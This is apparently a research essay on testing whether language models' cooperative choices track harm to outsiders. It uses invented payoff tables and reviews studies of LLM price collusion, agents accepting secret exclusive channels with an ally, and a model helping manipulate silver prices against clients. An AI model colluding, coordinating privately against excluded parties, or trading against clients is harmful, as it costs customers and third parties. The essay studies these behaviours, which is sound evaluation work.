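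The results for models are more encouraging. Cuhel and colleagues used 5 to 10 scenarios to calibrate predictions for each of seven models, then predicted each model's choices in other strategic scenarios. The predictions accounted for 51% of the variation on average and up to 70%. The scenarios all came from game theory, so the study did not test predictions in ordinary tasks.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief from its answers about probabilities, then uses that belief to predict its decisions, applying the same rule to every framing. Stronger models came closer to following a simple threshold, acting once their belief was strong enough. Weaker models followed the rule only loosely, and predictions for them became significantly less accurate in a new subject area. The study measures beliefs rather than concern for others, but a similar design could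 test whether the weight a model gives to others' payoffs, inferred from dictator games, predicts its choices in public goods games.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) reports the test closest to real work. In it, 41 open-weight models played six group games, then copies of each model worked in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports under a shared budget. Behaviour in the games predicted the accuracy, quality and completeness of the reports, even after controls for general ability. An alternative prompt design did not affect the game results.

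It is less clear that the games measured social preferences. In one game, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10 and earn twice the lowest effort in the group minus their own. If everyone chooses 10, everyone earns 10. A selfish player who expects the others to choose 10 will also choose 10, since any lower effort would earn less. Models that chose high effort in this game produced more accurate reports, but they may have chosen it only because they expected their partners to choose it too.

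These studies also don't show whether invariance itself improves prediction. To find out, researchers could measure how consistent each model's choices are across wordings, fit a rule to its choices under some of those wordings, and check whether the rules predict choices in new tasks better for the more invariant models. They would have to separately analyse models that always give the same answer, because those would be easy to predict whether or not they gave any weight to other people's payoffs.

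## What would a full battery show in a game with an outsider?

A full battery would show whether a model's choices depend on what happens to the outsider or on what the choice is called. A cooperation rate alone can't show this, because two players who cooperate may be helping everyone or profiting at the outsider's expense. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) warns that cooperation can harm the people it excludes, and that it often amounts to collusion when it undermines useful competition. The game, the three models and their choices in the following example are invented.

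### A prisoner's dilemma with a bystander

Two players each choose X or Y once, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the player's own payoff first and the partner's second, in dollars.

| | Partner picks X | Partner picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player picks X | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| Player picks Y | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

Choosing X instead of Y costs the player $2 whatever the partner does ($6 instead of $8, or $2 instead of $4). It gives the partner $4 more ($6 instead of $2, or $8 instead of $4). Each choice of X therefore raises the two players' combined payoff by $2.

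The game also includes an outsider, who makes no choice. Depending on the version, each X adds $3 to the outsider's payoff, leaves it unchanged or subtracts $6.

| Outsider's change per X | Chooser | Partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −2 | +4 | +5 |
| 0 | −2 | +4 | +2 |
| −6 | −2 | +4 | −4 |

Suppose a player values each of their own dollars at 1, each of the partner's at a, and each of the outsider's at b. If each choice of X changes the outsider's payoff by e, X is worth 4a + be − 2 more than Y to this player. The next table shows what four kinds of player would choose.

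| Player | a | b | Outsider +3 | Outsider 0 | Outsider −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | Y | Y | Y |
| Cares only about the partner | 0.6 | 0 | X | X | X |
| Cares only about the outsider | 0 | 1 | X | Y | Y |
| Impartial | 1 | 1 | X | X | Y |

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the impartial player and the one who cares only about the partner both choose X, so researchers would call both prosocial. Their choices differ only in the version where X harms the outsider. The impartial player then switches to Y, while the other still chooses X to help the partner.

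These payoffs also remove one explanation for label effects. Choosing X changes the payoffs by the same amounts whatever the partner does, so a player with fixed a and b doesn't need to predict the partner's move. A label that changes only that prediction should not affect this player's choice. It could still affect players who dislike unequal payoffs or who want to return a favour.

### Three models with the same average

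A researcher presents all three versions with each of three sets of labels: "X" and "Y", "cooperate" and "defect", and "join the price agreement" and "compete". Changing the labels doesn't change the stated payoffs. The table shows how often each model picks X, whatever the prompt calls it. The models' names stand for "payoffs", "wording" and "fixed".

| Model | Label for X | Outsider +3 | Outsider 0 | Outsider −6 |
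|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | X | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| P | Cooperate | 95% | 75% | 25% |
| P | Price agreement | 85% | 65% | 15% |
| W | X | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| W | Cooperate | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| W | Price agreement | 35% | 30% | 25% |
| F | Any of the three | 60% | 60% | 60% |

All three models pick X 60% of the time on average. In an analysis of variance, P's column averages differ from 60% by +30, +10 and −40 points, and the squares of these differences average 867. Its label averages differ from 60% by 0, +5 and −5 points, and the squares average 17. Payoffs therefore account for 867 / (867 + 17) = 98% of the variance. Payoffs and labels do not interact, because each label shifts all three rates by the same amount.

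For W, the outsider's payoff moves the rate by +5, 0 and −5 points, and the labels move it by 0, +30 and −30. The mean squares of these shifts are 17 and 600, so payoffs account for 3% of the variation. F's rate doesn't vary, so the payoffs' share is undefined (0/0).

With real data, the formula would produce a number for F even if the rates differed only by chance. With 100 replies to each of the nine prompts, chance alone would make the rates differ by a few points. On average, the calculation would attribute about a quarter of that noise to payoffs, a quarter to labels and half to their interaction. The researcher should therefore check that the rates vary more than they would by chance before dividing up the variation.

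### What a single label would have shown

If the researcher had used only the label "cooperate", W would look collusive, because it picks X 85% of the time and each X costs the outsider $6. Under "price agreement" alone, W would pick X 25% of the time and might seem to be refusing on principle. P picks X 15% of the time under that label, so the two models would look similar.

Concern for the outsider can't explain W's refusals. Under "price agreement", W turns down X 65% of the time even in the version where X would give the outsider $3 and raise the total by $5. P picks X 85% of the time in the same case.

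The label also changes which model looks most cooperative. Averaged over the three outsider payoffs, W picks X most often under "cooperate" (90%, compared with 65% for P and 60% for F). Under "price agreement", W picks X least often (30%, compared with 55% for P and 60% for F).

F would pass any invariance test, but it picks X as often when X costs the outsider $6 as when X gives the outsider $3. If two copies of F play the harmful version, the outsider loses 2 × 0.6 × 6 = $7.20 on average, compared with $2.40 for two copies of P under the plain labels. F might still care about its partner and choose somewhat randomly. The researcher could test this by removing X's payoff to the partner. If F still picks X 60% of the time, its choices are no evidence that it cares about the partner either.

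P clearly responds to the outsider's payoff, but the nine prompts don't show how much weight it gives to the outsider. Under the plain labels, the rate at which it chooses X falls from 70% to 20% as the outsider's loss rises from nothing to $6, so it would reach 50% at a loss of about $2.40 if the fall is linear. If P is indifferent at that point, then 4a − 2.4b = 2, where a is its weight on the partner and b its weight on the outsider. This fits a = 1 and b = 5/6, but also a = 0.6 and b = 1/6. Reducing the cost of X to the chooser from $2 to $1 would distinguish the two, because the 50% point should move to a loss of $3.60 if a = 1 and to $8.40 if a = 0.6.

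### What "price agreement" tells a player

The label "join the price agreement" adds legal information. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), price fixing is illegal under US antitrust law whatever the firms' intentions or claimed benefits. A player who wants to obey the law could therefore refuse in all three versions, including the one that helps the outsider. A selfish player might also refuse, for fear of a fine that the payoff table leaves out.

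The legal information comes from the word "agreement" as well as the high price. *Position* (2026), a paper on collusion between reasoning models, notes that major economies penalise explicit collusion, while tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without agreeing to, is largely legal. "Keep the high price" might therefore produce fewer refusals than "join the price agreement".

The label also suggests that customers will pay more, which is morally relevant. This matches the version in which the outsider loses $6 but not the one in which the outsider gains $3. As in Engel and colleagues' price-fixing stories, a refusal may reflect harm to customers that the payoff table leaves out, so W's low rates under this label are not clearly a failure. Its 85% rate under "cooperate" is harder to defend as concern for others, because the prompt states the outsider's loss and the word is no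 reason to ignore it.

A few extra versions would help explain W's choices.

| Extra version | What it would test |
|---|---|
| "Keep the high price" or "undercut" | Whether W objects to the agreement or to the high price |
| "X" or "Y", with a sentence saying that X breaks competition law | Whether legal information is enough without the label |
| "Join the price agreement", with a sentence saying that it is lawful and affects nobody else | Whether W objects to lawbreaking or unlisted harm, or reacts to the words alone |
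| "Cooperate" as the name for Y | Whether W follows the word to the other action |

If W's rate under "price agreement" returns to about 60% once the prompt says that the agreement is lawful and affects nobody else, W was probably responding to the lack of that information. If it stays near 30%, the words themselves are the more likely cause. Calling Y "cooperate" would not be misleading in the harmful version, since Y spares the outsider.

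### People also collude, but not at first

In *Conspiracy against the Public*, Johnsen and Kvaløy (2018) ran a similar game with 120 Norwegian students and called the actions A and B. Each pair played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which every round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. When the game ended, the students changed partners. Two cooperators earned 40 units each, and two defectors earned 25 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12.

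In one version, each defection also gave 25 units to a student organisation. Mutual defection then produced 100 units in total, compared with 80 for mutual cooperation. In the very first round, 35% of students cooperated in this version, compared with 55% in the ordinary game. But over all rounds with all partners, students cooperated more often when cooperating cost the organisation money (48%, compared with 37%). This difference was significant only at the 10% level.

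Johnsen and Kvaløy suggest that students expected little cooperation when it harmed the organisation, so those who met a cooperative partner felt more loyal to that partner. A battery with only a single choice would miss this effect. In another experiment, *Conditional Cooperation With Negative Externalities*, Engel and Zhurakhovska (2012) found that people were less willing to return a partner's cooperation when doing so harmed an outsider. They attribute this to guilt. People therefore seem to care about outsiders, but this concern may not last once they have found a partner to profit with.

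### Models that set prices

In simulated markets, customers are the outsiders, because they pay more when sellers keep prices high. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told pairs of models to maximise long-run profit, and prices rose above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the prompt repeated the focus on long-run profit than when it mentioned that a lower price could sell more. Prices also rose above the competitive level with GPT-5.2.

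High prices don't show that the models cared about the other seller. When Fish and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, it set higher prices, which suggests that it feared retaliation. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two DeepSeek-R1 sellers priced about 22% above the competitive level when told to maximise profit over a long horizon, while sellers told to care only about immediate profit priced competitively. Concern for the other seller should have raised prices in both cases. Selfish players can collude in a repeated game, so the invented example uses a single round.

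Telling a model not to collude can leave customers worse off. *Position* had two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model set prices in a market where the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93.

| Instruction | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 0.01 |

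The index measures profit, with 0 for competition and 1 for monopoly. It fell because the sellers priced so high that they lost sales, which made the instruction seem to work even though customers paid more. The rise to $1.90 could be partly chance, but the rise to $2.07 is clearer. *Position* attributes it to the extra text confusing the model, and GPT-5.4 followed the same instructions better. A battery should therefore record what the outsider receives as well as how often the players appear to collude.

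Neutral labels can confuse a model too. When *Position* replaced the words in the pricing problem with mathematical symbols, the average price rose to $2.83 and profits fell below the competitive level. This is another reason to check comprehension separately under each label.

### The same secret tool under different descriptions

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, came closer to a full battery by varying both how they described an offer and whether it would harm others. In four-player games, they offered models a private channel or private hints to share with one ally. The two excluded players make choices in the game but have no say in the alliance. The table shows how often three of the twelve models accepted the private channel.

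| Description | Qwen2.5 72B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and unfair | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The same, without calling it unfair | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Neutral, but still private and exclusive | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| With ethical concerns | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the first description, most models behaved like GPT-4.1, and ten of the twelve accepted each tool at least 98% of the time. Only Qwen and Claude refused, but they often accepted the same tools under the neutral description. That description changes the meaning because it leaves out a warning about harm. In the invented game, by contrast, the prompt states the outsider's loss under every label.

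Zeng and Rudzicz also offered tools that were open to every player on equal terms. Qwen accepted these every time but refused the unfair ones, so its refusals depended on what the offer said about other players. Claude refused the fair tools as well, so its refusals alone don't show concern for the other players. Under the neutral description, both models accepted the collusive tools more often (49% to 100%) than the harmless ones (0% to 37%). This comparison isn't exact, because the harmless tools also did different things, but it gives no sign that either model was avoiding harm.

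### Labels and requests without a change in the harm

Other studies change how the game is described but not what happens to outsiders. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), every model cooperated more when researchers put a social dilemma in a moral context, and GPT-4o's behaviour changed the most. Cooperation was the morally endorsed choice in these contexts, so the result can't show whether the models would cooperate when doing so harmed an outsider.

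Lorè and Heydari found that GPT-3.5 tended to cooperate less in a meeting of chief executives or a conference on environmental commitments than in a chat between friends. Cooperation between firms may harm the public, while joint environmental commitments should help it, so concern for outsiders would not predict low cooperation in both. But the prompts gave no payoffs for outsiders, and some of the differences were not significant.

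Margolin (2026), in *A Push Down the Mountain*, tested how Gemma 3 12B responded to requests to manipulate a market. The model played a bank's silver trader, and a trader at another bank asked it to help push the price down or up. Some of the bank's clients had stop-loss orders, which trade automatically when the price reaches a set level, so moving the price could cost them money. Each wording appeared in ten simulations, with six scored requests per simulation.

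| Wording of the request | Traded as asked | Clients' total losses |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | $0.76 million |
| Gain | 10% | $1.21 million |
| Credit | 18% | $1.27 million |
| Loss | 25% | $1.77 million |
| Blame | 33% | $2.81 million |

The neutral version of the first request was "Can you help me push silver down?" The loss version added "If it stays up here, we're both underwater", which adds information about both banks' finances. The blame version also made the model responsible for fixing the problem. A trader might reasonably take these additions into account, but they give no reason to care less about the clients. Margolin counted any trade in the requested direction, so the model may have made some of these trades for other reasons.

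Gemma could see the clients' stop-loss orders, but Margolin didn't vary them independently of the wording. The results therefore show that wording affected how often Gemma traded as asked, but they don't show whether the clients' losses made it do so less often. Running the same requests without stop-loss orders would test this. If Gemma then traded as asked more often under every wording, the clients' losses had probably been lowering its rates. If its rates stayed the same, it would resemble model W, which follows the wording and largely ignores the harm to others.
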